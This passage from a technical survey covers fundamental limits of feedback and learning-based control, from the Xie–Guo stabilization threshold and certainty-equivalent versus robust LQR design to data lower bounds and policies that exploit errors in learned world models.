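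For the other half, suppose an adversary chooses each value of f only when the controller needs it. When y(t) lies a distance δ outside the range of earlier outputs, f(y(t)) can be anything within Lδ of the value of f at the nearer end without contradicting the earlier data. The controller must choose u before the adversary picks the value, so u can shift the interval of possible next outputs, which is 2Lδ wide, but cannot narrow it. Wherever the interval lies, one of its ends is at least Lδ from the middle of the range, and the adversary picks that end. The range therefore grows at least as fast as the equation for B allows. If L is 3/2 + √2 or more, it grows forever, and the adversary's choices are all values of one fixed function in F(L).

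This argument does not depend on how the controller computes u. Even with unlimited memory and computing power, the controller cannot determine from past outputs which of the remaining values f takes at a new point. It can determine that value only after the plant has moved there. When L is too large, each step creates more uncertainty than the resulting observation removes.

Control can be impractical well below the limit. If the two starting outputs are one unit apart, the equation for B implies that the adversary can make the range grow to at least 42 units at L = 2.5 under any controller. At L = 2.9, the range reaches about 900 billion units before the output has to turn back.

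A designer can get past the limit by changing the problem. If f is known to be linear, two well-separated outputs nearly determine its slope, so even a slope of 100 is manageable. Data collected before the controller takes over also help by narrowing down f. The designer can also sample faster. Guo considers dx/dt = f(x) + u, where |f(x)| is at most L|x| plus a constant and the controller updates u every h seconds. A stabilizing controller exists if Lh is below ln 4, or about 1.39, and none exists if Lh is above 7.53; the survey leaves the cases in between open. Between two samples, a deviation can grow about fourfold when Lh is ln 4 and about 1,900-fold when it is 7.53.

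### More parameters and more dimensions

The limit can remain even when the form of f is known. Guo considers f(y) = θg(y), where the number θ is unknown and g is a known function that grows as y^b. With Gaussian noise, a controller based on least squares stabilizes the plant if b < 4. If b is 4 or more, every controller fails with positive probability, because g amplifies the error in its estimate of θ faster than the estimate improves. With many unknown parameters, growth only slightly faster than linear can make stabilization impossible.

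The limit also tightens if f depends on several past outputs. For two past outputs, with distances measured as the sum of the absolute differences, Guo's condition rules out stabilization when L is above about 1.8. *Feedback Capacity over Networks* (2017) calls 3/2 + √2 the Xie–Guo constant and asks whether networks of connected plants have a similar critical value.

The scalar proof fails for plants with vector states because the visited points no longer form a range with two ends. Liu (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems*, treats stabilization as a game in which the adversary chooses the plant's response after seeing the control. Liu proves that every dimension d has an exact threshold Γ_d. One feedback law works for all L below Γ_d, but when L is at or above Γ_d, every law fails for some f, even without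 disturbances.

| Dimension d | Threshold Γ_d |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.91 |
| 2 | between 1.4 and 2.91 |
| 100 | between 1 and 1.141 |
| 1,000 | between 1 and 1.020 |

For large d, the threshold Γ_d is approximately 1 + (ln d)/(2d). If L is below 1, the plant stays bounded without any control, because f brings distant states closer together. Feedback therefore adds the amount by which Γ_d exceeds 1. With one state variable, feedback can keep the plant bounded for slopes almost three times as steep as without control, but with 1,000 variables the increase is less than 2%.

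## Linear regulators learned from data: the cost of an estimated model

Before a controller runs, engineers often excite the plant, record its inputs and outputs, fit a model to the data, and use the model to compute a controller that then stays fixed. If the plant is linear, a moderate amount of data usually gives a good model, and the runaway growth in the Xie–Guo problem does not arise. But the fitted model is never exact, so engineers have to choose between ignoring the remaining error and guarding against it.

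### Ignoring the error or guarding against it

Certainty equivalence means computing the optimal controller for the fitted model as if it were the true plant. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, analysed this approach for the discrete-time LQR problem, where the plant is x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t). If the estimates of A and B are each off by at most ε, and ε is small enough, the excess cost over the optimal controller is at most a constant times ε².

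To guard against model error, Dean and colleagues' *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2017) had proposed estimating a model, bounding its error, and designing a controller using both. The bound on excess cost is proportional to the model error ε, so halving ε halves the bound, whereas for certainty equivalence halving ε cuts the bound to a quarter.

A plant with one state shows where the square comes from. Let x(t+1) = ax(t) + u(t) + w(t), where the noise has variance 1, the cost is the average of x² + u², and the true value of a is 2. The optimal controller is u = −kx with k = 1.618, and its average cost is P = 4.236. Any other stabilizing gain k̂ has

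excess cost = (k̂ − k)²(1 + P)/(1 − (a − k̂)²).

This is the scalar case of a formula used for LQR in *Fundamental Limitations of Data-Driven Control* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The cost is flat at its minimum, so a small error in the gain has a second-order effect on it. The gain error is roughly proportional to the model error, and the excess cost is about 7.2 times the square of the error in a.

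This holds only for small errors because the denominator falls to zero as the closed loop approaches instability. That happens here if the estimate of a is as low as 1.41. Certainty equivalence then chooses a gain of 1, and the state no longer decays.

For the robust design, the engineer knows only that a lies within ε of the estimate, and minimizes the highest cost over that range. If ε is below about 0.35, the most unstable plant in the range has the highest cost, so the robust gain is the LQR gain for that plant. For larger ε, the best gain equals the estimate, which keeps both ends of the range equally far from instability. The table gives the excess cost as a percentage of the optimal cost.

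| Error bound ε | Certainty equivalence, estimate too low by ε | Certainty equivalence, too high by ε | Robust, too low by ε | Robust, exact | Robust, too high by ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 1.6% | 0% | 1.6% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 9% | 6% | 0% | 6% | 24% |
| 0.6 | unstable | 57% | 9% | 18% | 186% |

Robust design's caution worsens performance unless the estimate is too low, but at ε = 0.6 it still stabilizes the plant in the case where certainty equivalence fails. A fixed gain k stabilizes every a between k − 1 and k + 1, so robust design can stabilize the plant for any ε below 1, whereas certainty equivalence can fail once the error exceeds 0.59.

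Doubling ε from 0.1 to 0.2 roughly quadruples the excess cost of both designs, so in this example the robust controller's actual loss also grows with the square of ε. The cost of the worst plant in the range grows linearly. With an estimate of 2, it exceeds 4.236 by 0.39 at ε = 0.1 and by 0.80 at ε = 0.2. A guarantee derived from the worst case can therefore be linear even when the loss on the true plant is not. The two bounds alone do not prove that certainty equivalence performs better, though Mania and colleagues point out that Dean and colleagues had observed better performance in experiments with small errors.

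Dean and colleagues also tried a design that guarantees only stability, and it outperformed their full robust design when the error was small. Mania and colleagues explain that the stability constraint no longer affects the solution once the error is small enough, so the method produces the certainty-equivalent controller.

Both guarantees are far too conservative to use as design rules. For the plant above, Dean and colleagues' bound applies up to an ε of about 0.05, where it allows an excess of about twice the optimal cost. Mania and colleagues' main theorem applies only if the error in a is below about 0.00001. They chose simple constants over sharp ones, and the useful part of their result is the rate. They conclude that robustness matters when the uncertainty is moderate, and that certainty equivalence is better once it is small.

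### From model error to data

The error of a fitted model typically shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of samples. The excess cost of certainty equivalence therefore falls as 1/N, while the guaranteed bound on the robust controller's excess cost falls as 1/√N.

The difference between the square law and the linear bound also matters if the controller keeps learning as it runs. It then has to add random noise to its control inputs, because data from a smoothly controlled plant contain little information about the plant's dynamics. Suppose this noise has variance v and the controller runs for T steps. Ignoring constants, the noise adds vT to the total cost, and the model error falls to 1/√(vT). Under the square law, the model error adds 1/v over the whole run. The total, vT + 1/v, is smallest at v = 1/√T, where it grows as √T. With the linear bound, the best total grows as T^(2/3). Over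 a million steps, the totals are 1,000 and 10,000 units of cost respectively, before constants.

Mania and colleagues extended the square law to LQG control, but the constant in front of ε² depends on the plant and the cost function. Doyle's 1978 example suggests that this constant can be very large.

### A lower bound for any learning method

Lee and colleagues worked out this constant in their study of learning LQG controllers. They consider an engineer who records N separate runs of a plant with unknown parameters θ and converts them into a fixed linear controller by any method. For large N, the expected excess cost is at least

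Tr(H · FI⁻¹)/(4N).

The matrix H is the second derivative of the cost with respect to the parameters used for the design. It measures how quickly performance deteriorates when the engineer designs for slightly wrong parameters. FI is the Fisher information in one run, which measures how well the data distinguish between nearby parameter values. With a single unknown parameter, the bound is H/(4N·FI), so it is large when performance is sensitive to errors in a parameter that is hard to estimate from the data.

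Applying the same calculation to certainty equivalence shows why this ratio appears. The best estimate of one parameter has a variance of about 1/(N·FI), and an error δ in the parameter raises the cost by ½Hδ², so the average excess cost is H/(2N·FI). For the plant with a = 2, H is 14.4. If the data come from running the optimal controller, each sample contributes 1.17 to the Fisher information, and about 150 samples reduce the average excess cost to 1% of the optimal cost.

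Certainty equivalence thus has the same rate as the lower bound, and Lee and colleagues call it asymptotically optimal if the true plant belongs to the fitted class. The two expressions differ by a factor of two, so the theorem allows for a method that needs half as much data but rules out one with a faster rate. The theorem also applies when the controller is given a longer history of measurements, a common remedy in reinforcement learning.

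The bound applies to the worst plant in a small neighbourhood of the given one. Otherwise, a method that ignored the data and always returned the right controller for one particular plant would appear to learn with no loss of performance. N must also exceed a threshold that depends on the plant and on how the engineer collected the data. Below that threshold, a fixed robust controller that ignores the data may do better than one learned from them.

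### Fragile designs need more data

To connect this bound with Doyle's counterexample, Lee and colleagues built a sampled version of his plant. It has two unstable poles at 2, a sensor that measures one of the two states, and an actuator of unknown strength θ, whose true value is 1. A parameter σ sets both the variance of the sensor noise and the weight on control effort. As σ falls, the optimal cost approaches a constant, 29 by direct calculation, while H grows as 2,048σ^(−3/2). The Fisher information stays roughly constant if the data come from running a fixed stabilizing controller. Making σ a hundred times smaller therefore hardly changes the optimal cost, but achieving the same excess cost takes a thousand times as much data.

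The reason is that for small σ, the regulator and the Kalman filter each have a slow mode that shrinks by a factor of 1 − √σ per sample. An error in the actuator's strength links the two modes, so disturbances build up in one and then again in the other. Either mode alone would make the sensitivity grow only as σ^(−1/2).

At σ = 0.01, the optimal loop becomes unstable if the actuator is 0.1% stronger than in the model. For smaller σ, the tolerance is about σ/8. To avoid instability, certainty equivalence therefore needs a standard error well below σ/8, which takes an amount of data proportional to 1/σ². This grows faster than the σ^(−3/2) in the lower bound as σ shrinks, so for very small σ most of the data are needed just to make the loop stable.

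Measuring both states increases the margin, so the regulator tolerates an actuator about 10% too strong at σ = 0.01, but this margin also vanishes as σ approaches zero. The guaranteed margins of continuous-time LQR do not apply to sampled control. Lee and colleagues also give a version with a stable plant, where H again grows as σ^(−3/2), but with a much smaller factor of 2.53.

A better sensor makes a controller harder to learn. With less measurement noise and a smaller penalty on control effort, the optimal design becomes more aggressive and relies more heavily on the model. Loop transfer recovery would restore some robustness, but it permanently raises the nominal cost, which outweighs the benefit once data are plentiful.

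Such a change to the design cannot remove a difficulty that comes from the plant. In another of their examples, the plant has two poles at 1 and a zero at 1 + ξ. In discrete time, a zero outside the unit circle acts like a right-half-plane zero. As ξ shrinks, the zero approaches the poles and the measurements contain less information about the state. The optimal cost grows as ξ^(−3), and the lower bound on the excess cost due to learning grows as ξ^(−4)/N. Halving ξ therefore multiplies the optimal cost by 8 and the lower bound by 16, so the bound grows even relative to the optimal cost.

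A third plant shows that better control and easier learning can require different sensors. Its sensor measures the first state plus s times the second. Between s = 0 and s = 3, raising s lowers the optimal cost and makes the design less sensitive to the unknown parameter, but it also makes that parameter harder to identify. The best s is therefore larger when the engineer has many recorded runs than when there are few. Calculating it requires the true value of the parameter, which the engineer does not know, so Lee and colleagues suggest designing for the worst plausible value instead.

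### Balancing a pole from camera images

In *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?* (2021), Xu, Lee and colleagues tested whether such limits also affect controllers that learn from images. They simulated a 1 m, 0.1 kg pole on a 1 kg cart and hid the upper part of the pole from the camera. The controller had to balance the pole using the position of the highest visible point. This is the stick-balancing problem of Leong and Doyle, in which looking lower creates a right-half-plane zero.

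The table gives the minimum peak of |T| for each height of that point. These values come from the pole and zero in the equations of Xu and colleagues, with 50 samples per second. T multiplies the errors in the visual measurements.

| Highest visible point | Peak of \|T\|, at least |
|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 1 |
| 0.9 m | 2.1 |
| 0.8 m | 2.9 |
| 0.7 m | 3.9 |

For each height, they trained one neural network on depth images and another on colour images, using 40,000 labelled images for each. The networks estimated the point's position with typical errors of 0.03% of its range from depth images and 0.25% from colour images. If the range includes every position the simulation allowed, these errors are about 0.5 mm and 4 mm. Some controllers received the exact position instead, which separated the effect of hiding the pole from that of noisy vision.

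Xu and colleagues compared two ways of learning a controller. In the first, they applied random forces to the cart until the pole tilted more than 15° or the cart moved more than 0.6 m. They then fitted a linear model to the recordings and computed an H-infinity controller for that model. In the second, they used model-free reinforcement learning, which improves a control policy by trial and error. Each trial lasted up to ten seconds.

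When less of the pole was visible, both methods needed more data and their final performance was worse. Noisier vision also did more harm, as the role of T suggests. The limit still applied to reinforcement learning, even though it used no model. For small tilts the plant is nearly linear, and the worst-case bound then applies to nonlinear controllers too.

The experiment supports the trend the theory predicts more than its numbers. In the equations, all of the pole's mass is at its tip. A uniform pole, like Leong and Doyle's stick, would have no right-half-plane zero at any height in the table. The calculated bounds therefore apply to the simulation only if its pole also had all its mass at the tip. Lee and colleagues offer their lower bound as a theoretical explanation for the extra data these controllers needed, but the bound covers linear plants and not images.

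Learning without a model can also produce a fragile controller if the objective is poor. Xu and colleagues cite Venkataraman and Seiler (2019), who found that standard gradient descent on Doyle's counterexample produces controllers with poor margins. Gradient descent minimizes the same cost as the LQG formulas, and that cost does not penalize poor margins.

### A waterbed across possible plants

With little data, the engineer's assumptions about the plant matter as much as the measurements. A controller that favours the most plausible plants does well if the true plant is among them and badly if it is not. He et al. call this tradeoff a waterbed effect and first explain it with a problem that involves no control.

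Suppose θ is an unknown number between −1 and 1, and an instrument gives one reading z with a Gaussian error of variance 0.5. The risk of an estimate is its mean squared error, which may depend on θ. He and colleagues compare three estimates by integrating this risk over all θ from −1 to 1:

| Estimate of θ | Risk at θ = 0 | Risk at θ = ±1 | Integrated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reading z | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
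| Always 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.667 |
| Bayesian, all θ equally likely | low | higher | 0.392 |
| Lower bound for any estimate | – | – | 0.372 |

The interval has length 2, so the average risks are half as large. Always guessing zero has a lower risk than using the reading when θ is within 0.71 of zero, and a higher risk outside that range. The Bayesian estimate moves the reading towards the middle by an amount chosen for average performance over the whole interval.

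The lower bound comes from weighing bias against variance. Let b(θ) be the average error of an estimate when the true value is θ. The Cramér–Rao inequality says that its variance is at least 0.5(1 + b′)², where b′ is the slope of b. An estimate that pulls readings towards the middle has a negative slope, which lowers this minimum but adds b² to the risk. The integrated risk is therefore at least the smallest possible value of

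∫₋₁¹ [b² + 0.5(1 + b′)²] dθ.

Minimizing over all functions b gives the equation b = 0.5b″, with b′ = −1 at both ends. Its solution is b = −0.71 sinh(1.41θ)/cosh(1.41), which makes the integral 0.372. The integrand rises from 0.15 in the middle to 0.39 at the ends. An estimate can have a lower risk than this integrand at some values of θ, but its integrated risk cannot fall below 0.372, so its risk must be higher at others.

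The name recalls Bode's integral, which describes a tradeoff between frequencies for a single plant. The new result describes a tradeoff between possible plants, only one of which is real. Bode's integral is also an equality that every stabilizing controller must satisfy, while the new result is only a lower bound, so a poor estimate can be improved without getting worse for any plant. For example, clipping readings to [−1, 1] reduces the risk at every θ in the interval. More data also lowers the bound towards zero but does not change Bode's integral.

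For control, He and colleagues replace the estimate with a controller and the squared error with excess cost. In their simplest case, the output is θu plus noise, θ lies between 0 and 2, and the controller chooses u after one noisy reading of θ. Certainty equivalence has an integrated risk of 0.178. A controller that minimizes the average risk over the interval achieves 0.039, close to the lower bound of 0.038. Part of this advantage comes from knowing the interval, which certainty equivalence doesn't use, so it responds to a negative reading with an input of the wrong sign.

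They also tested four LQR designs on plants of the form x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + noise, where the pair (A, B) lay within 0.4 of (0.5, 0.5). Each design learned a controller from 20 samples. No design was best for every plant. A Bayesian design with a prior concentrated near the centre of this region did better there than one with a uniform prior, but worse near the edge. All four did worst when B was small and A was close to 1, because such plants respond weakly to the input and are hard to identify. All the plants were stable without control, so the test does not show how the designs compare when a poor estimate could destabilize the loop.

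### A model of the wrong form

More data reduce these costs only if the class of models contains the true plant. Otherwise, the estimate converges to the model in the class that best fits the data, and the remaining error does not shrink. In a variant of the Doyle-type example by Lee and colleagues, the engineer estimates one actuator coefficient correctly but assumes a value for the other that is wrong by ε. The excess cost then scales as ε²H, however much data the engineer collects. Since H grows as σ^(−3/2), even a small ε can produce a large excess cost.

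The plant with one state shows how such an error can go undetected. Suppose x(t+1) = 2x(t) + 0.5u(t) + w(t), but the engineer believes that the coefficient of u is 1 and estimates only the coefficient of x. The data come from a controller u = −cx. Least squares then gives 2 + 0.5c for the coefficient of x, which compensates for the mistake about u. The fitted model predicts the next state as accurately as the true one, so no statistical test on these data can distinguish the two.

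The compensation works only for the controller that produced the data. With c = 2.2, the estimate is 3.1, and the certainty-equivalent controller's cost is 3.5% above the optimum. With c = 5, the estimate is 4.5 and the excess is 49%. Apart from sampling error, these percentages do not depend on the number of samples.

Adding random probing to the input would expose the mistake, because the model would predict the effects of the probing wrongly. Estimating both coefficients would solve the problem, but it also requires probing, because under u = −cx alone the data determine only the combination 2 − 0.5c, which infinitely many pairs of coefficients satisfy. Lee and colleagues point out that a controller close to the optimum can produce data that contain no information about a parameter the design needs.

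Probing around one operating point may still miss an error elsewhere. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (Sattar, Jedra et al., 2026) argues that the simplifications behind the linear theory, such as easy exploration and the separation of estimation from control, often fail in real systems. In one of its examples, a capacitor charges from a fixed voltage source through an adjustable resistor, whose conductance is the input. The capacitor's voltage changes at a rate proportional to the input times the difference between the source and capacitor voltages. A linear model fitted at 20% charge would overestimate the input's effect eightfold at 90% charge.

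## Policies trained inside a learned world model

Unlike the fitted models in the previous section, which have only a few coefficients, a learned world model is usually a neural network. It predicts how an environment will respond to actions, and it can replace the environment during training. A policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, can then be trained in simulated runs, which need only computing time. But training reinforces any behaviour that scores well in those runs, even if it works only because the model is wrong, a problem researchers call model exploitation.

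### Fireballs in Doom

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) demonstrated the problem in a scenario from the video game Doom. Monsters throw fireballs, and the player tries to survive for up to 2,100 time steps, or about a minute. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played at random. They trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers and another to predict the next frame and whether the player would die. An evolutionary algorithm then tuned a small controller entirely inside this learned model of the game.

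The controller soon learned two behaviors that do not work in the real game. It moved in a way that kept the monsters in the world model from firing, and when a fireball did begin to form, it could move in a way that made the fireball vanish.

Ha and Schmidhuber countered this by making the imagined game more random. Their model predicts a probability distribution over next frames, and a temperature setting controls how widely it samples from that distribution. At a temperature of 0.1, it nearly always produces the most likely continuation, in which no monster ever fires. The table gives average survival times, with standard deviations across runs.

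| Temperature | Imagined score | Real score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

The imagined score is the policy's nominal performance. Raising the temperature from 0.10 to 1.15 cuts this score by more than half but raises the real score more than fivefold. The policies with the best imagined scores survive no longer in the real game than random play, which lasts 210 steps. At 1.30, the imagined game becomes too hard to learn from, and both scores fall. Only tests in the real game could show which temperature was best.

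### The gap in current world models

Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, measured the same gap in a battle game with 206 units, in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. The policy controlled one team and trained only in imagined episodes of 1,400 time steps. In the real game, it played against the game's built-in neural network. The map favors the side called radiant, which wins every time that network plays itself. All the win rates below are for the radiant side, because the policy never won from the other side.

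Trained with the game's own reward and short episodes, the policy won none of its 300 real games. Longer episodes and a redesigned reward raised this to 34%. But with further training, the policy repeatedly collapsed to almost no wins within four to six updates, while its results inside the model kept improving. No quantity Kieto measured inside the model tracked the collapse, and the correlations with real wins were all 0.37 or weaker. Kills and deaths in real games did track it, with correlations above 0.8, because the policy was learning to avoid fights. The model gave too much reward for safe play, and the training objective penalized deaths.

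Rohrs' adaptive controller failed in a similar way. Its measured error kept shrinking while the loop lost robustness, which the controller did not measure.

Kieto stopped the collapse by removing the death penalty and adding a term that keeps the policy close to the version with the best real results so far. These changes, together with continual retraining of the world model on the policy's latest real games, raised the win rate to 70% (421 of 600 games). The result comes from a single game and opponent, and the final training runs were not repeated. Reaching it took about 46,000 real games, most of them used to choose between versions of the policy.

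Robotics researchers report the same failure but give fewer measurements. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a humanoid robot had to pick up a box. Its policy learned to put a hand into a lifting pose, and the imagined box then jumped into its grasp. In another imagined run, the hand pulled the box closer without touching it. *PlayWorld* (2026) describes training runs in which a robot's policy improved according to the model while its real success rate fell.

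*Dream-MPC* (2026) found only a small gap between predicted and actual returns on a task of swinging a simulated two-link pendulum upright, in three training runs with ten test episodes each. The planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step, so feedback from the simulated pendulum kept correcting its errors.

Three mechanisms can produce such gaps, and they call for different remedies.

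### Choosing the best of many estimates

Suppose that every policy has a true return of 100, and that each estimated return has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 10. The probability that all n estimates lie below a value x is Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ(x) is the probability that a single estimate does. On average, the highest of 10 estimates is therefore 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 is 3.24 above it. The policy with the highest estimate appears to have a return of about 115 when there are 10 policies and 132 when there are 1,000, although its true return is still 100.

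This makes the forecast wrong but doesn't harm performance, since all the policies are equally good. It does harm performance when some estimates are noisier than others. For example, if the designer adds a policy that is truly worth 110 and knows its value exactly, that policy comes first only if every other estimate falls below 110. This happens 18% of the time with 10 rivals and practically never with 1,000, so a wider search makes the choice worse.

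If the policies differ in quality, selection still helps. Suppose their true returns also have a standard deviation of 10. The policy with the highest estimate out of 1,000 then has an average estimate of 146 and an average true return of 123, so its estimated advantage over the average policy is twice its true advantage. Policies scored in the same world model often share errors, which reduces this exaggeration because shared errors do not change the ranking.

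Choosing the policy with the best score can overstate its performance even without a world model, as the real games in Kieto's study show. The policy that looked best before continual retraining had won 45% of the 60 games used for selection, but it won only 34% of 300 new games. The gap is 1.9 standard errors of a 60-game average, about what picking the best of 20 equally good policies would produce. In Doom, the score of 1,092 is the best of five temperatures, but each was tested in 100 runs, so selection can have inflated the score by only about 65 steps.

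An independent test removes this bias. More runs in the same world model remove only the noise between runs, because the model's errors affect every run.

### Errors that compound

Even a small error per step can matter over a long run. The standard result is the simulation lemma, introduced by Kearns and Singh in 2002. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) sharpened it. Each step's reward is between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps ahead is weighted by γᵗ, so the highest possible return is h = 1/(1 − γ), which is also the effective horizon. The lemma assumes that the model assigns at most a fraction δ of the probability to the wrong next states.

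Start the model and the real environment in the same state. At each step they can stay together with a probability of at least 1 − δ, so after t steps they still agree with a probability of at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. In the worst case, one of them earns 1 per step after they separate and the other earns nothing. If the model predicts rewards correctly, the error in a policy's return is therefore at most

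Σ γᵗ[1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ] = δh(h − 1)/(1 + δ(h − 1)).

The original lemma lacks the denominator because it allows the model to misplace the same probability repeatedly. The table compares the two bounds for δ = 1%.

| Effective horizon and highest return | Original bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

A model that is 99% accurate at each step can thus misestimate a policy's return over 100 steps by about half the maximum possible return. The policy that performs best in the model may fall short of the truly best policy by up to twice the error bound, because the model can underestimate the return of the truly best policy and overestimate the return of the one that performs best in the model.

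These are worst cases, and real errors can be much smaller. Even with an error of 0.1% per step, the argument would guarantee only 25% agreement at the end of one of Kieto's 1,400-step episodes, yet a policy trained on such episodes won most of its real games. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) explains part of the difference. It splits the gap between imagined and real cost exactly into two sums over the states that the real system visits. One sum contains the errors in the predicted cost of each step, and the other contains the errors in where the system goes next, weighted by their effect on later costs. Errors of opposite sign cancel in these sums, whereas the simulation lemma assumes that all errors have the same sign.

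The probability bound also doesn't measure how far apart the imagined and real states are. A neural network that takes its own predictions as input can diverge like an unstable plant. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) found that predictions for a simulated running robot diverged after about ten steps. They normalized the network's internal signals, which limits how far a prediction can move in one step, so the imagined state can drift at most linearly with time.

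### States with little data

The other two mechanisms would operate even if the model were equally accurate everywhere. In practice, a model is most accurate in situations that are common in its training data, and optimization changes which situations occur. Training steers the policy towards rarely seen states whose return the model overestimates and away from those whose return it underestimates, so most of the errors the policy encounters are overestimates.

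Kieto measured this shift. On the original training games, the first world model predicted the right number of tower falls, and 71% of those it predicted happened. The next table shows how successive world models did on 100 new games played by the final policy. The last two columns give errors after 200 steps.

| World model | Predicted tower falls / real ones | Predictions that were right | Hero position error, cells | Hero health error |
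|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.79 | 29% | 22.8 | 127.5 |
| After first retraining | 1.27 | 40% | 13.6 | 79.6 |
| After continual retraining | 1.16 | 52% | 9.7 | 69.4 |
| Assume no change | – | – | 28.5 | 104.9 |

The original model predicted hero health less accurately than assuming that it would not change. To measure the effect of retraining the model, Kieto froze the original and retrained versions and trained the same starting policy in each. The policy won 53% of its games before this training, 49% after training in the original model, and 58% after training in the retrained one. The 9-point difference between the two trained policies has a 95% interval of 3.5 to 14.7 points.

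The model still has some errors after continual retraining. Heroes die less than half as often in the model as in the real game, and the trained policy loses 3.3 heroes for every one it kills. Stuns are rare in the model, and the policy seldom uses them to set up a kill. Kieto infers that a policy's skills match what its model gets right, but does not test this by changing the model. The policy played in much the same style before the retraining.

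The humanoid's developers also ran the exploiting policies on the real robot and trained the model on the results, after which the box no longer moved by itself. The data have to come from the policy that exploits the model, because other policies may never visit the states where the model is wrong.

### Misranked policies

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a world model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality. For environments with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that nearly every imperfect model is exploitable when policies can vary continuously. The exceptions are models that rank all policies correctly and cases in which all policies are equally good.

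Imagined and real returns both change smoothly with a policy's action probabilities, so the proof compares the directions in which they increase. If these directions match everywhere, the two returns rank policies identically. Otherwise, some small change to a policy raises the imagined return and lowers the real one. Restricting the choice to nearly optimal policies does not prevent this.

The theorem guarantees that a misranked pair exists but not that training will find it or that the mistake will be costly. The paper therefore also asks when a model can misrank two policies by more than ε both in imagination and in reality. This cannot happen if the effective horizon is at most

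H = ½[1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

The safe horizon H is the number of steps at which Lobel and Parr's bound reaches the tolerance ε. For a tolerance of 1 and a model error δ of 1%, H is 11 steps. Cutting the model error a hundredfold, to 0.01%, raises H only to 101 steps, because H grows roughly as √(ε/δ).

### What caution gains and costs

If the designer cannot collect more data, the policy can still avoid situations in which the model is unreliable. One common method trains an ensemble of models on the same data and subtracts a penalty from the imagined reward wherever the models' predictions disagree. Ni and colleagues added this penalty at different strengths to a method that normally has none. They trained 100 models and picked one at random for each imagined run. The policy had a memory, so it could learn from experience which model fitted best.

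The table gives average real scores on two sets of tasks with simulated walking, running and hopping robots.

| Penalty strength | 12 D4RL tasks | 9 NeoRL tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 |

The effect of a penalty varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. A penalty raised the score on one hopping task from 54 to 106, but even the weakest penalty cut the average on four maze tasks from 43 to 5. The comparison also favours having no penalty, because Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings without one, using scores from the real environment. Methods designed around caution did slightly better than theirs, with best averages of 83.6 on the D4RL tasks and 73.3 on the NeoRL tasks.

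A choice between two slot machines shows how caution can reduce a policy's earnings. The data cover only the first machine, which pays out half the time. A sufficiently cautious policy always plays that machine and earns 0.5 per play on average. If the second machine's payout rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a player who knew which machine was better would average 0.625 per play. A policy that briefly tries the second machine can get close to this over many plays, and it loses only a little if that machine turns out to be worse.

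Ni and colleagues got better results with larger ensembles, whose main drawback was the extra computing. Their average D4RL score was 80.1 with 100 models and 65.9 with 5.

Shortening the imagined runs, a standard defence against compounding errors, made the results much worse. Each run ended when the models' disagreement passed a threshold. Lowering that threshold from the highest disagreement in the data to the 90th percentile reduced the average D4RL score from 80.1 to 22.5. When a run is cut short, a learned estimate has to supply the value of everything that follows. With a discount factor of 0.99, this estimate has a weight of 90% after 10 steps and 5% after 300. Without a penalty, the estimate was much too optimistic, and this did more harm than the world model's errors over long runs.

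Other methods filter imagined experience instead of penalizing it. *HaWMPO* (2026) scores imagined robot runs by how likely they are to be hallucinated and uses the scores to limit each run's influence on training. The review *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that a strict filter discards useful experience, while a loose one admits states the model cannot predict.

Adversarial training goes further by changing the model to make the policy fail. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains the world model to minimize the policy's return while keeping its relative entropy from the fitted model within a set limit, much like the adversary of the scalar regulator. Chen and colleagues report the best results among the methods they compared when random noise disturbs the environment, and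 results similar to those of leading methods when it does not. If so, their method gains robustness with little loss of nominal return. An earlier adversarial method, RAMBO, averages 68.9 on the D4RL tasks in Ni and colleagues' comparison, and Chen and colleagues attribute its weakness to guarding against too many possible models.

An adversary can also help improve the model itself. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) perturbs the training data in the directions that most increase the model's prediction error, then trains the model on the result. This prepares the model for states a planner might steer toward, without making the planner more cautious.

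### Do control limits predict fragile agents?

For agents that act in a feedback loop, the theorems in the earlier sections partly support the idea that optimizing an agent for high performance must make it fragile in some other respect. When a neural network that takes 0.3 seconds to react to a camera image balances a 1.5 m stick, it faces the same lower bound on the peak of |T| as a person with that delay, at least for small movements. Several other limits, including the minimum data rate for an unstable plant, hold for every causal controller, however it was trained. As the theory predicts, the learned pole-balancing controllers in the previous section got worse when the camera saw less of the pole.

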